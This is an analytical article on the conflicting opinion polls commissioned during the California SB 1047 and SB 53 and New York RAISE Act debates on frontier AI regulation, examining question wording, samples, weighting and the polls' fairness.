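# Rival opinion polls in the California and New York debates on frontier AI bills

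## The bills, and what a poll about an unfamiliar bill measures

In 2024 and 2025 the legislatures of California and New York passed three bills that put safety duties on the developers of the largest and most expensive artificial intelligence models, which the industry calls frontier models. Supporters and opponents both commissioned polls to show that voters agreed with them, and the results conflicted sharply. In August 2024, for example, a poll of Californians from the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, found 70% support for the first of the bills, SB 1047, while one from the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28%.

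Public opinion seldom moves 42 points within a month, and a gap that size is far too wide to be random sampling error. The remaining explanations are the people each pollster reached and the wording it read to them. Judging the wording requires some knowledge of what the bills contained.

### The three bills

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations, as well as versions of them fine-tuned (trained further) for more than $10 million. It targeted catastrophic harm from weapons of mass destruction, and from cyberattacks or autonomous crimes that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) lists the duties in the version the legislature passed. A developer had to take "reasonable care" to avoid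 causing such harm, publish a redacted safety protocol, assess each model before release, keep the ability to shut down any model it controlled, and hire an outside auditor every year. The state attorney general would have enforced these duties in court. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic gave it measured support after winning some amendments. The Assembly passed it 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate passed it 30–9 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and ignored whether they were used in risky settings.

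The bill's text also changed during the polling. On 15 August Wiener removed a proposed new state regulator and the criminal penalty for perjury, so a question written in early August described a stricter bill than the one Newsom vetoed.

SB 53 grew out of Newsom's veto of SB 1047. He convened a working group of experts whose leaders included the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a prominent critic of SB 1047. After the group reported in June 2025, Senator Scott Wiener rebuilt SB 53, a narrower bill, around its advice, and announced the change on 9 July in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. As passed, the bill requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, with redactions, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, according to *What They Are Saying*, a press release from Wiener's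 office. It also protects employees who reveal serious risks and gives the state a public computing cluster, CalCompute. The attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations, but the bill creates no new liability for harm caused by an AI system. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill before he signed it, according to Winshell (2025) in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. California still has no law setting a standard that a model must meet before release, as Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, but in September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on shutdown switches and mandatory independent checks.

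New York's RAISE Act, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, has two quite different versions. Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores got the first through the legislature in June 2025. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. It required them to have a safety protocol and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also barred them from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to a summary by the law firm Willkie (2025). Critical harm meant 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Fines ran up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*.

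Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025. She reportedly signed the text as passed in return for a promise that lawmakers would enact her changes in January (Mondaq, *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*). The amending bill, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals and replaces the June text. It removes the ban on deployment, lowers the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and keeps the 72-hour deadline. The main duties now fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish and follow a safety framework. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and New York opened its registration portal for developers in November 2026 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026).

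"Support for AI safety legislation" can mean support for shutdown powers and yearly audits, for a ban on dangerous releases, or for a duty to publish documents. A poll on one of these is weak evidence of support for the others.

### When the question supplies the knowledge

Most people asked about abortion or taxes in an issue poll already have a view, but few have one on a state technology bill. Only 43% of the Americans in a survey by The Economist/YouGov (2014) said they followed government and public affairs most of the time, and even they would not necessarily know what a California bill would require of a software company.

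When a bill is unfamiliar, pollsters describe it and then ask for a view. MR Online published an account of two polls on a Florida law on teaching about sexual orientation in schools. The pollsters apparently assumed that most people knew little about the law, so each question included some information about it. ABC News described it in one short sentence of its own, while a poll reported in the Wall Street Journal quoted a paragraph of the legislation. Respondents in the two polls were reacting to different texts, but both sets of answers were reported as opinion on the same law.

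The description therefore becomes part of what the poll measures. For example, a pollster could truthfully tell respondents that SB 1047 would require developers to be able to switch off a model in the face of a catastrophe. The pollster could also truthfully report Li's warning, quoted by Kohler, that the bill would "stifle innovation" because other developers would hesitate to build on a model that its maker might switch off. A question is one-sided if it describes a bill using only the case for it or only the case against it. A two-sided question gives arguments from supporters and opponents before asking for a view. That is fairer, but the pollster still has to choose the arguments, and one side's may be more vivid.

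Someone who says "support" after hearing that a bill requires safety testing may well have a sincere and stable preference for safety testing, so the answer has some meaning. But that preference is doubtful evidence of support for the bill itself, because the respondent has never heard about its thresholds, costs or enforcement.

### Opinions on laws that do not exist

Survey researchers have tested how readily people give opinions without any knowledge by asking them about made-up things. Around 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people about repealing the "1975 Public Affairs Act", which did not exist. About a third of respondents gave an opinion for or against it anyway, and up to 10% did even when offered a "no opinion" option, according to *Other Problems with Polls*. When the polling company YouGov repeated the exercise in Britain, 18% took a side,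 split evenly, as Jones reports in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* The answers changed when the question named a party's position on the act.

In *Fictitious issues revisited*, Sturgis and Smith (2010) asked a British sample about an invented Monetary Control Bill. People who called themselves interested in politics were more likely to offer a view on it, while people who knew more about politics were less likely to. Sturgis and Smith concluded that respondents used party loyalty and the current political argument to work out what the bill was probably about and answered on that basis, rather than at random.

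Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys*, ran a version closer to most recent polling. They asked 1,288 members of a German online panel whether their opinion of 14 organisations, six of them invented, was mostly positive or mostly negative. A random half of the respondents saw a "don't know" button. The others could avoid giving an opinion only by skipping the question, and were not told that they could skip it.

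| Invented organisation | No "don't know" button: positive / negative | With the button: positive / negative |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental Court | 69% / 17% | 48% / 15% |
| Coastal Aid Agency | 65% / 13% | 32% / 9% |
| Prague Energy Transition Initiative | 43% / 22% | 14% / 8% |
| World Space Agency | 39% / 20% | 14% / 7% |
| German Nuclear Forum | 33% / 33% | 12% / 12% |
| Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation | 23% / 17% | 3% / 4% |

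Respondents had only the name to go on, and their answers depended heavily on it. Pollsters often summarise a result as net support, the percentage in favour minus the percentage opposed. Calculated the same way, an imaginary environmental court scored +52 and an imaginary nuclear lobby scored zero. A foundation with an uninformative name drew few opinions once people could decline to give one. If two or three words can affect answers this much, a paragraph about bioweapons, or about small businesses leaving the state, can presumably affect them more.

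Andersen and colleagues also timed the answers. Responses to an invented organisation took about three seconds on average, and quicker answers were more likely to be opinions. They think online respondents do pick up the cue in a name, but without much thought. This is less reassuring than the account by Sturgis and Smith, who used face-to-face interviews. A poll on an unfamiliar AI bill at least measures people's general attitude to regulating AI if they reason their way to a guess, but it also measures how they fill in surveys if they click the first plausible answer. A poll about a real bill gives respondents more to think about than a name, so these figures cannot be applied directly to SB 1047.

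### Answer options, agreement and order

"Not sure" means that a respondent has no opinion, while "neutral" means an opinion in the middle, though some people choose "neutral" as a polite way of saying they have none. Both options draw people away from "support" and "oppose", so a poll that includes these options will tend to show a lower percentage in favour than a poll that includes neither, even if public opinion is the same. Net support changes less, because the extra options usually draw from both sides.

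Some respondents also say yes to whatever a question proposes because that is easiest, a tendency survey researchers call acquiescence. When Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans about an obscure Agricultural Trade Act, nearly two-thirds of those who gave an opinion favoured it. Schuman and Presser took this as a sign that people were guessing at the act's meaning, but Andersen and colleagues point out that acquiescence could produce the same result. Either way, asking plainly "do you support this bill?" probably gives the bill a small advantage. If rival pollsters both ask it that way, the advantage appears in both results and cannot explain the gap between them.

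Earlier questions affect the answers to later ones. In the study by Sturgis and Smith, interest in politics more strongly predicted whether people gave an opinion on the invented bill when the interviewer had asked about that interest first, presumably because people who had just said they were interested felt obliged to have an opinion. In a poll on an AI bill, ten questions about the dangers of AI would prepare respondents for the eleventh differently from ten about the cost of living. Readers can check for this only if the pollster publishes a topline, which gives the full wording and overall result of each question, and keeps the questions in their original order.

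### Samples, weights and margins

Much current polling uses online panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to take surveys, often for small rewards. The pollster sets quotas, such as a certain number of women or people under 30, and fills them from the pool. People who join panels may still differ from other people in ways that no quota covers. Andersen and colleagues used a panel with quotas for age and sex, but still called it a convenience sample and warned against generalising from it.

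A poll's results also depend on whom it surveys. Some polls cover all adults, others registered voters, and others likely voters, those the pollster expects to turn out given their voting history or stated intentions. Likely voters tend to be older than adults in general, so two polls can get slightly different results even with identical wording.

Weighting corrects a sample whose makeup doesn't match the population's. If young men make up 6% of the sample but 12% of the population, each young man's answers count double. This reduces bias but makes the result less precise, because it depends more heavily on fewer people.

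The margin of error expresses that precision. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* support the bill, the margin at the usual 95% level is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 people and an even split, this gives ±3.1 percentage points. The Economist/YouGov survey had 1,000 respondents, but its stated margin was ±4.2. The square of the ratio between these margins, about 1.8, is called the design effect. If weighting accounts for all of it, the survey was about as precise as a random sample of 540 people. The margin on net support is wider, up to twice the margin on a single percentage, because a person who changes sides changes both the share in favor and the share against.

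If each of the August 2024 polls had a generous margin of error of ±5 points, the margin on the difference between them would be √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points. The actual difference was 42 points. But the formula covers only chance in who ended up in the sample, and it assumes random selection, which online panels do not use. It does not account for question wording, so a pollster could ask a million people a badly slanted question and still report a margin of a tenth of a point.

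### What counts as a push poll

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2022) uses "push poll" to mean political telemarketing disguised as a poll. The callers want to spread a damaging claim to as many voters as possible and have no interest in the answers. They typically ask only one or a few questions, all about a single candidate or issue and either all negative or all positive. Other signs are that the callers give no name or a false one, and that they may call many thousands of people. People often call a poll a push poll because they dislike its wording, but AAPOR reserves the term for this practice, which it considers worse than asking a slanted question.

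Campaigns also commission message tests, which are surveys that try out arguments, including harsh ones, to learn which work. AAPOR considers these tests legitimate. They typically reach between 400 and 1,500 people, ask for age, education and party, and usually mention both sides of an issue or more than one candidate. AAPOR still holds them to the same ethical standard as any other poll, asking whether they include false or misleading statements and whether they treat respondents fairly.

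By AAPOR's strict definition, a survey of several hundred voters with published results is not a push poll, however loaded its question, because a few hundred people are too few to be worth persuading. In political argument, people often use the term more loosely for any survey with a heavily slanted question. The looser usage points to a real problem that AAPOR's definition was not written to cover. When an interest group publishes a slanted poll in the last weeks of a legislative session, it hopes to sway the legislators and journalists who will see the percentage, probably without the question that produced it.

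## Polls by the bill's sponsors that gave only the case for SB 1047

SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. In California, a bill's sponsors are outside organisations that formally back it and help to draft it. Groups tied to two of these sponsors paid for polls in 2024. Both polls gave voters nearly the same short description of the bill, with no argument against it. The sponsors also cited a third poll, from the Latino Community Foundation, another supporter of the bill.

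### The polls and their results

David Binder Research, a firm that polls and tests messages for campaigns and advocacy groups, interviewed 800 likely California voters from 18 to 22 May 2024, the week the State Senate passed the bill. The firm's memo, *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), does not name the client. A month later, *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), an edition of Politico's California newsletter, Playbook, identified the client as the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm is the Action Fund.

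The firm sampled from the voter file, the official list of registered voters, and reached people by phone, text and email in English and Spanish. This method is usually sounder than filling quotas from an online panel, so there is more reason to doubt the questions than the sample.

In the poll, 77% of respondents supported the proposal, and 55% of all respondents chose "strongly support". Support was 82% among Democrats and 73% among both Republicans and independents, which the memo presents as rare agreement across parties. But the poll's description of the proposal mentioned no politician or party. As with YouGov's fictitious act, a party cue might have changed the answers, and the gap between the parties might have widened if respondents had learned that a San Francisco Democrat wrote SB 1047.

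Support rose to 82% after the interviewers gave more information about the bill's "core provisions". The memo omits that information, so a reader can't tell whether voters liked the details or were responding to more arguments in favour. It also omits the percentage opposed, so a reader can't calculate net support. The 23% who didn't initially express support could be mostly opponents or mostly undecided.

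In the poll's other prominent result, 86% of respondents called AI safety rules an important priority for California. Only 61% called them "very important", although according to the memo's opening paragraph the "vast majority" consider action a very high priority. People can call many things important when they don't have to choose among them. When the Latino Community Foundation (2024) asked Latino voters in California about the top issues facing the country, they overwhelmingly named the cost of living, housing costs, and jobs and the economy.

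YouGov ran the second poll from 11 to 13 September, before Newsom had decided whether to sign the bill. It surveyed 1,136 registered voters nationwide. The topline, Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), gives the full wording of two questions and every answer. On the first, 78% supported the bill, 12% opposed it and 10% were not sure. On the second, 80% wanted Newsom to sign it and 20% wanted him to reject it, with no "not sure" answer shown.

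The group put the 80% in the headline of its press release, Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). That figure came from the second question, on which support was higher than on the first but net support was lower, at +60 compared with +66. If no one switched sides between the questions, the 10% who were unsure on the first split roughly 2 points for signing the bill and 8 for rejecting it when they had to choose.

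YouGov's weights varied little and imply a design effect of about 1.14, which makes the sample roughly as precise as a random sample of 1,000 people. The stated margin of error of ±3.1 points accounts for this. However, an omnibus survey usually combines questions from several clients, and the topline doesn't show which questions respondents answered before those on the bill.

The Latino Community Foundation's poll is harder to judge because Economic Security Project Action cited its Question 34 as showing 75% support for SB 1047 without quoting the question. BSP Research interviewed 902 Latino voters in California online and by phone, with a stated margin of error of ±3.3 points. The Evelyn and Walter Haas, Jr. Fund and the California Community Foundation paid for the poll. The foundation's announcement offers the topline results as a download but mentions neither the bill nor the 75%. Without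 the question's wording, the figure is weak evidence that Latino voters supported this particular bill.

The foundation reported that 8 in 10 respondents would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supports regulating AI to make it "safe, secure, and trustworthy". This question is also one-sided, since few voters want unsafe AI. Another result showed less alarm, with 56% calling AI "just a new tool" and 44% considering it a bad idea that would cost jobs, according to Governing's *What Do California Latinos Think About AI?*, a reprint of a Sacramento Bee report.

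### How the description compares with the bill

In Binder's three-sentence description, the bill would require "California companies" developing the most powerful new AI systems to test them for safety risks before release. If testing showed that a system "could be used" to cause catastrophic harm, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards". The description's examples of such harm were the creation of biological weapons, a shutdown of the power grid and "disrupting" the financial system. The attorney general could hold a company accountable for failing to test or add safeguards. YouGov first explained that California's legislature had passed the bill and that it could have effects nationwide, then repeated Binder's description almost word for word.

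The bill changed between the two polls. The version the California Legislature passed, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), differs in several ways from the draft of 5 June, which dates from two weeks after Binder finished interviewing.

"California companies" is too narrow for either version, because both define a developer by what it does with an AI model and don't limit the term to companies in the state. "Most powerful" is fair, given the threshold of $100 million in training costs. Including that figure would probably have helped the supporters, because it addresses the worry that the bill would burden small startups.

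The bill did require tests before release, as the description claims, but several duties began before a company started training a model. The company first had to protect the model against theft and misuse, write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down. Someone who heard only about tests before release would probably think the bill required just a final inspection, although it regulated the whole development process.

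The bill names biological weapons, covering their creation or use "in a manner that results in mass casualties". An attack on the power grid falls under its category of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill doesn't name the financial system, but its definition of critical infrastructure includes systems vital to economic security. The description omits the bill's threshold of mass casualties or $500 million in damage, so "disrupting" could include a brief outage in card payments. It also omits crimes committed by an AI system acting with little human oversight, which are less familiar than a blackout and perhaps harder to believe.

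The words "could be used" fit the June draft better than the final bill. The draft dealt with "hazardous capability", meaning that a model could make such harms significantly easier to cause. The final bill's test was whether the model posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling them, and it excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. By September, YouGov's description was therefore somewhat out of date, though few respondents would have noticed the difference.

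The most important phrase in the description, "reasonable safeguards", is only partly accurate. The final bill did require developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophic harm. But it also barred them from releasing a model if an unreasonable risk remained, as the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech explained. The description suggests that a company would find a problem, fix it and carry on. Under the bill, a company might also have had to abandon a product that had cost it more than $100 million.

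The last phrase, about the attorney general, is accurate but vague, because "held accountable" could equally mean a warning letter. According to *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, if a developer broke the rules and failed to take reasonable care, and harm resulted, the penalty could include damages and a fine in proportion to the cost of training the model.

### What the description left out

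The description covers testing, safeguards and enforcement, but omits most of the other duties and institutions in the bill.

| Provision | Draft of 5 June 2024 | Bill as passed | In the description? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut down the model | Required | Required | No |
| Statement of compliance | Yearly, under penalty of perjury | Required, without the perjury penalty | No |
| Outside audits | "As appropriate" | Yearly from 2026 | No |
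| Safety protocol | Copy to a state agency | Redacted copy published | No |
| New state body | Frontier Model Division | Board of Frontier Models | No |
| Checks on customers buying large amounts of computing power | Required | Required | No |

The yearly audits came from amendments that a California Assembly committee proposed after Binder's poll, so YouGov could have described them but Binder couldn't. Not every omission helped the supporters, because many voters might have liked independent audits or the bill's protection for employees who report dangers. A shutdown requirement could appeal to people who fear AI but worry those who build products on someone else's model.

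Leaving out the arguments against the bill matters more than leaving out some of its provisions. Respondents heard three examples of what AI might do to society, but nothing about how the bill might affect the industry. By June, more than 140 founders of AI startups had signed a letter from Y Combinator, an investor in young companies, arguing that the bill could drive talent out of California. They also objected to vague language and to liability for other people's misuse of their models, as Playbook reported. Developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, had a particular reason to worry about liability because they have little control over copies. Neither description mentions these concerns or the cost of complying.

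### Nearly the same result in California and nationwide

Binder found 77% support in California, and YouGov found 78% nationwide four months later. The similar results suggest that the description reliably produces support in the high seventies, regardless of the polling firm or whether respondents come from a voter file or an online panel. They also suggest that knowledge of the bill had little effect on the answers, since voters nationwide had less reason than Californians to have followed it but responded in almost the same way.

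Some of the similarity between the two polls could be due to chance. The margin of error on the difference between them is about 5 points, and they differed in timing, sample and introduction. YouGov, for example, began by telling respondents that the legislature had already approved the bill, which may have made it seem more respectable. The difference in party mix between California and the country probably matters little, because support in Binder's poll varied by only 9 points between parties.

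The agreement between the polls cannot confirm that 77% of Californians wanted SB 1047, because both used the same slanted question. A national poll also cannot show whether the industry's campaign that summer had changed minds in California.

In the same month, from 12 to 25 September, researchers from USC and two California State University campuses surveyed 1,685 likely California voters. USC's *State poll* (2024) reported 56.9% in favour of SB 1047 and 14.7% against. Support was 20 points below Binder's figure and 21 points below YouGov's 78%, but opposition was less than 3 points above YouGov's. Most of the gap with YouGov's support figure reflected a larger share who took neither side, 28% compared with 10%. The USC release summarises the bill as a requirement to adopt safety measures but doesn't quote the question, so wording may not be the only cause. Still, the bill seems to have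 had majority support without the sponsors' description, though with many more people undecided.

### From a "proposal" to a coalition

The sponsors made stronger claims as they repeated the results. Binder's published description refers only to a "proposal", but Economic Security Project Action's September press release reported that 77% of California voters favoured "the bill". It also described the 66% who distrusted technology companies on safety as "over two-thirds". The release called national support bipartisan, although the YouGov topline has no results by party.

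After the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a statement by the sponsors Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, listed "77% of California voters" in the coalition that "came together to support SB 1047", alongside unions, researchers and the Latino Community Foundation. Unions and researchers had chosen to join a campaign, while the voters polled had answered a question about a proposal that many of them had probably never heard of. In the same statement, an Encode Justice official warned of the three harms from the poll in exactly the same words, so the pollsters' description was also the campaign's message.

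### Whether the question was fair

The best defence of the description is that it states the bill's central duty. SB 1047 was long and technical, and people will listen to only a few sentences of description in a poll. The bill's purpose was to have powerful models tested and prevent catastrophic harm, and the audits and protocols were ways of achieving it. A voter can reasonably support that purpose and leave the details to legislators.

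A pollster might also have good reason to leave out some of the opponents' claims, but not all of them. The startup founders argued that the perjury provision could send them to jail if someone misused their software, a claim Wiener called "completely and utterly untrue". Repeating it in a poll might have misled respondents. But a question could have attributed the warning about lost talent to the bill's opponents without endorsing it, as two-sided questions normally do.

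The more serious problem is that almost nobody opposes "reasonable safeguards" against biological weapons. Respondents must imagine that a test has already found a danger, and the description then calls the remedy reasonable. Opponents of SB 1047 disputed whether its duties were reasonable and whether developers could know what the law required of them. Large AI companies, including some that fought the bill, had already promised to test their models voluntarily. Someone could therefore agree with nearly everything in the description and still think SB 1047 was a bad law.

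The question is somewhat more informative because it mentions the attorney general, so respondents could tell that the duties would be legally enforceable. Their answers are good evidence that most voters wanted more than voluntary promises, but much weaker evidence about liability for misuse, a ban on releasing some models or the cost of compliance, which respondents never had to weigh against the danger. Supporters of New York's RAISE Act nevertheless used a similar description in their own polling the following year.

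## The AI Policy Institute's three surveys of summer 2024

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) surveyed Californians about SB 1047 three times between early July and late August 2024. Unlike the bill's sponsors, it gave respondents some of the opponents' arguments as well as the supporters'. It found 59% support in July, 65% in early August and 70% in late August, all below the 77% that David Binder Research had found with a one-sided question in May.

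AIPI is an advocacy group that runs its own polls. Daniel Colson founded it to press for oversight of AI. *New Poll*, its press release on the July survey, ends with a description of the group, which says AIPI polled to "gauge and shape public opinion" and to "pressure lawmakers to take action". Its core mission was to demonstrate that the public had valid concerns about AI and wanted regulation. This is awkward for a pollster, because it means AIPI had decided on the conclusion beforehand. The description also acknowledges that AI mattered less to voters than other political issues did.

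AIPI also had ties to the bill's supporters. It worked with Encode Justice, which later became a sponsor of SB 1047, on a survey about SB 294, Senator Wiener's earlier outline for an AI safety law (*Poll Finds Majority of Californians Back Safeguards on AI Usage*). The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, helped to publicise the July survey. Its *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) begins "We are releasing a new poll" and goes on to argue for the bill. Neither group said in its announcement who paid for the survey.

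These ties are a good reason to read AIPI's questions closely, but they don't show that the questions were unfair. AIPI also made its questions easier to check than Binder's client did, by publishing a topline with all 15 questions from its July survey.

### Who answered

AIPI surveyed 1,000 people online, in English, on 9 July. Of these, 59% supported the bill, 20% opposed it and 22% were not sure. The margin of error was ±5.2 points. The press release describes the 1,000 as "California voters", while the topline, AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), calls them "California respondents", which could include people who don't vote.

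The second survey, on 4 and 5 August, had another 1,000 respondents and a margin of error of ±4.9 points. AIPI's release on it, *Poll*, reported that 65% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. On 28 August, the day the Assembly passed the bill, The American Prospect reported 70% support in the third survey but did not give the percentage opposed. That survey's margin of error was about ±4.2 points. In its headline for the third survey, AIPI added that Californians would blame Governor Newsom for an AI-enabled catastrophe if he vetoed the bill.

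The July survey's margin of error, ±5.2 points, is wide for 1,000 people. It implies a design effect of about 2.8, so the survey was only as precise as a random sample of about 355. The early August survey was as precise as a random sample of about 400. AIPI weighted the July answers by education, gender, race, 2020 vote and "survey engagement", presumably a measure of how attentively people answered. The list does not include age, but this probably had little effect on the main result, since support varied only between 56% and 60% across three age groups.

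AIPI has since changed its methods. For one poll in *New Polling* (2026), it surveyed 3,969 likely voters in eight states, weighted them by age and other factors, and took account of whether they had passed attention checks. The design effect was about 1.8. AIPI still publishes polls in support of AI legislation, including one on three congressional bills on AI chip security.

### The July question

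The first question in July opened with a one-sentence summary of SB 1047, which said that the bill would require companies developing advanced AI to conduct safety tests and make them liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they had not taken "appropriate precautions". Respondents then read a paragraph of arguments from supporters and another from opponents before saying whether they supported the bill.

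The summary sounds neutral and names no party or politician, but "appropriate precautions" are as hard to object to as the "reasonable safeguards" in the sponsors' polls. The phrase also nearly repeats the end of the supporters' argument, that California must make sure developers take "appropriate safety precautions". Respondents therefore encountered the supporters' main idea twice, first as a plain description of the bill.

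The summary left out the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down and the proposed Frontier Model Division, the state body that would have overseen compliance. It described developers as liable only after a catastrophe, but as The American Prospect explained, the attorney general could also sue over an imminent threat to public safety.

AIPI gave supporters the more frightening examples. They warned that future models could be used for cyberattacks or to help develop biological weapons. Opponents said that the bill would harm innovation, create needless red tape and push companies out of California, and that small and open-source developers would suffer most. AIPI gave the opponents' case slightly more space, 55 words to 47, and put it last.

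It did use some of that space badly. One of the claims it attributed to opponents was that supporters were "fear mongering". Some opponents did talk this way, but this is an accusation about motives, and a respondent who had just read about biological weapons might have found it rude or complacent. AIPI could instead have given the real argument behind the accusation, that nobody had shown such catastrophes to be likely enough to justify the bill's costs. It could also have mentioned the worry that developers would be liable for other people's misuse of their models, which was central to the startup founders' campaign.

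The question, like the sponsors' description, left out the $100 million threshold. This helped the opponents because they were warning about the bill's effect on small developers.

The question leaned towards the bill, but much less than the sponsors' question did. The party results suggest that the opposing arguments had an effect. AIPI found 71% support among Democrats, 51% among independents and 44% among Republicans. Support was 11 points lower than in Binder's poll among Democrats and 29 points lower among Republicans, as one would expect if warnings about red tape and departing companies appealed more to conservatives. The two firms also recruited their respondents differently, so wording may not explain the whole difference.

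### From 74% to 47% in one survey

The July survey found different levels of support depending on the question. AIPI asked about the bill as a whole, then about eight of its elements, and then about what politicians should do.

| What AIPI asked about | In favour | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety measures to prevent hazardous capabilities | 74% | 5% | 20% |
| Cybersecurity, testing and risk management | 73% | 9% | 18% |
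| Emergency shutdown | 73% | 6% | 20% |
| Liability for catastrophic harm | 70% | 9% | 20% |
| Testing for capability to cause catastrophic harm | 67% | 11% | 22% |
| **The bill, after both sides' arguments** | **59%** | **20%** | **22%** |
| Cloud companies tracking who builds AI models | 59% | 11% | 31% |
| A public cloud computing platform | 54% | 11% | 35% |
| The Frontier Model Division | 53% | 13% | 34% |
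| Newsom signing the bill | 52% | 14% | 34% |
| The respondent's legislators voting for the bill | 47% | 15% | 38% |

The questions about the bill's elements were one-sided and mentioned no arguments or costs. The 74% came from a question about requiring safety measures "to prevent hazardous capabilities and risks to public safety", which amounts to asking whether prevention is good. Support was 21 points lower for the Frontier Model Division, the agency that would do some of this prevention work, but only 13% opposed it. Most of the difference was in "not sure" answers, perhaps because the agency's name means little to someone who has just heard of it.

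The fall from 59% to 47% is more revealing, because supporting a bill and wanting one's representatives to vote for it ought to be nearly the same thing. At least 12% of the sample, or one in five of the bill's supporters, did not ask for a yes vote. Opposition also fell, from 20% against the bill to 15% wanting a no vote. By then respondents had read about eight elements of the bill, with no mention of their drawbacks, and had gone through both sides' arguments a second time. If this material had been persuading them, support should have risen. More probably, many had only a weak view of a bill they had learned about a few minutes earlier, and were reluctant to tell a politician how to vote on it.

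AIPI later asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, and its topline shows no "not sure" answer for that question. In response, 60% chose "just right", 25% "not aggressive enough" and 14% "too aggressive". Nearly everybody gave an opinion on the bill's strictness, although 38% had just been unsure how their legislators should vote on it. In Andersen and colleagues' experiment, people likewise gave opinions on invented organisations when they had no "don't know" button.

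For a group hoping to put pressure on legislators, the most relevant question was whether voting for SB 1047 would affect their re-election. A yes vote would make 38% of respondents more likely to vote for a legislator and 16% less likely, while 47% said it would make no difference. AIPI left this modest advantage for the bill out of its press release, along with the 47% who wanted their legislators to vote for it and the 53% who backed the new division. Colson called the results a "decisive public mandate for AI regulation", a strong description when fewer than half of respondents wanted the bill passed.

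The release also contains some clear errors. It reports 73% support for testing models, but the topline gives 67% for testing and 73% for emergency shutdown. It reports tech workers' support for liability as 60%, when it was 73%. These were probably copying mistakes, since only the first makes the bill look more popular. The release also describes support as "even higher" among independents than among voters overall, although it was lower, at 51% compared with 59%.

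### How much the tech workers' answers show

AIPI and the Future of Life Institute both emphasised that 64% of respondents who worked in tech supported the bill and 17% opposed it. The result was useful to supporters because much of the opposition came from the technology industry and claimed to speak for the people in it.

The crosstabs in AIPI (2024), which break the answers down by group, omit the number of tech workers. In the survey, 71% of tech workers supported the Frontier Model Division, compared with 51% of everyone else and 53% of the whole sample. These figures imply that tech workers made up roughly a tenth of the weighted sample, or around 100 people. If weighting affected them as much as it affected other respondents, the margin of error on their answers was about ±16 points.

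Their answers were also inconsistent. Although 64% wanted Newsom to sign the bill if it passed, only 46% wanted their legislators to vote for it. The lead of 64% to 17% is probably too large to be due to chance, so more of these tech workers favoured the bill than opposed it. But the survey can't show that they supported it more than other Californians did, 58% of whom were in favour. Someone who "works in tech" might also sell phones or run payroll and have no particular knowledge of frontier models.

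### The August questions on Anthropic's amendments

By early August the AI company Anthropic was asking for changes to the bill, and AIPI designed much of its second survey around those changes. AIPI's release paraphrases five questions that each offered a choice between a stricter and a milder version.

| Issue | Stricter option | Milder option |
|---|---|---|
| The bill overall | 55%: good policy as it is, because AI is increasingly powerful and safety comes first | 23%: make it less strict, because it goes too far and may chill innovation |
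| When the law should act | 69%: enforce safety standards before any harm | 17%: hold companies liable only after catastrophic harm |
| Whistleblower protection | 69%: broad, covering contractors and any safety concern | 17%: narrow, covering only direct employees and breaches of the safety policy |
| Frontier Model Division | 56%: keep it | 16%: remove it |
| Published safety protocols | 51%: no redactions | 25%: allow redactions |

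AIPI did offer a real choice on each issue, but several of the choices were lopsided, at least as AIPI paraphrased them. In the second choice, few people would pick the option of waiting for a catastrophe. There is a respectable case for that milder option, because when nobody yet knows which precautions work best, a company facing huge damages has a strong reason to find out, and detailed rules may require the wrong ones. Nothing in the release suggests that respondents heard this argument. Similarly, "broad" protection sounds better than "narrow" protection when nobody mentions its possible drawbacks.

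The first choice tied each position to a reason. A respondent who thought the bill was too vague, but had no fear for innovation, couldn't express that view with either option. Opinion was most closely divided on redactions, where people can easily guess why a company might want to keep part of a security document private.

Colson concluded that Californians "oppose Anthropic's attempts to water it down". The answers support only a narrower conclusion, that respondents generally prefer stricter rules to laxer ones. AIPI's main question also omitted the feature that AIPI said voters were determined to keep, the state's power to act before harm occurred. In July and again in late August, AIPI summarised SB 1047 in that question as requiring safety tests and creating liability for harm that had already happened.

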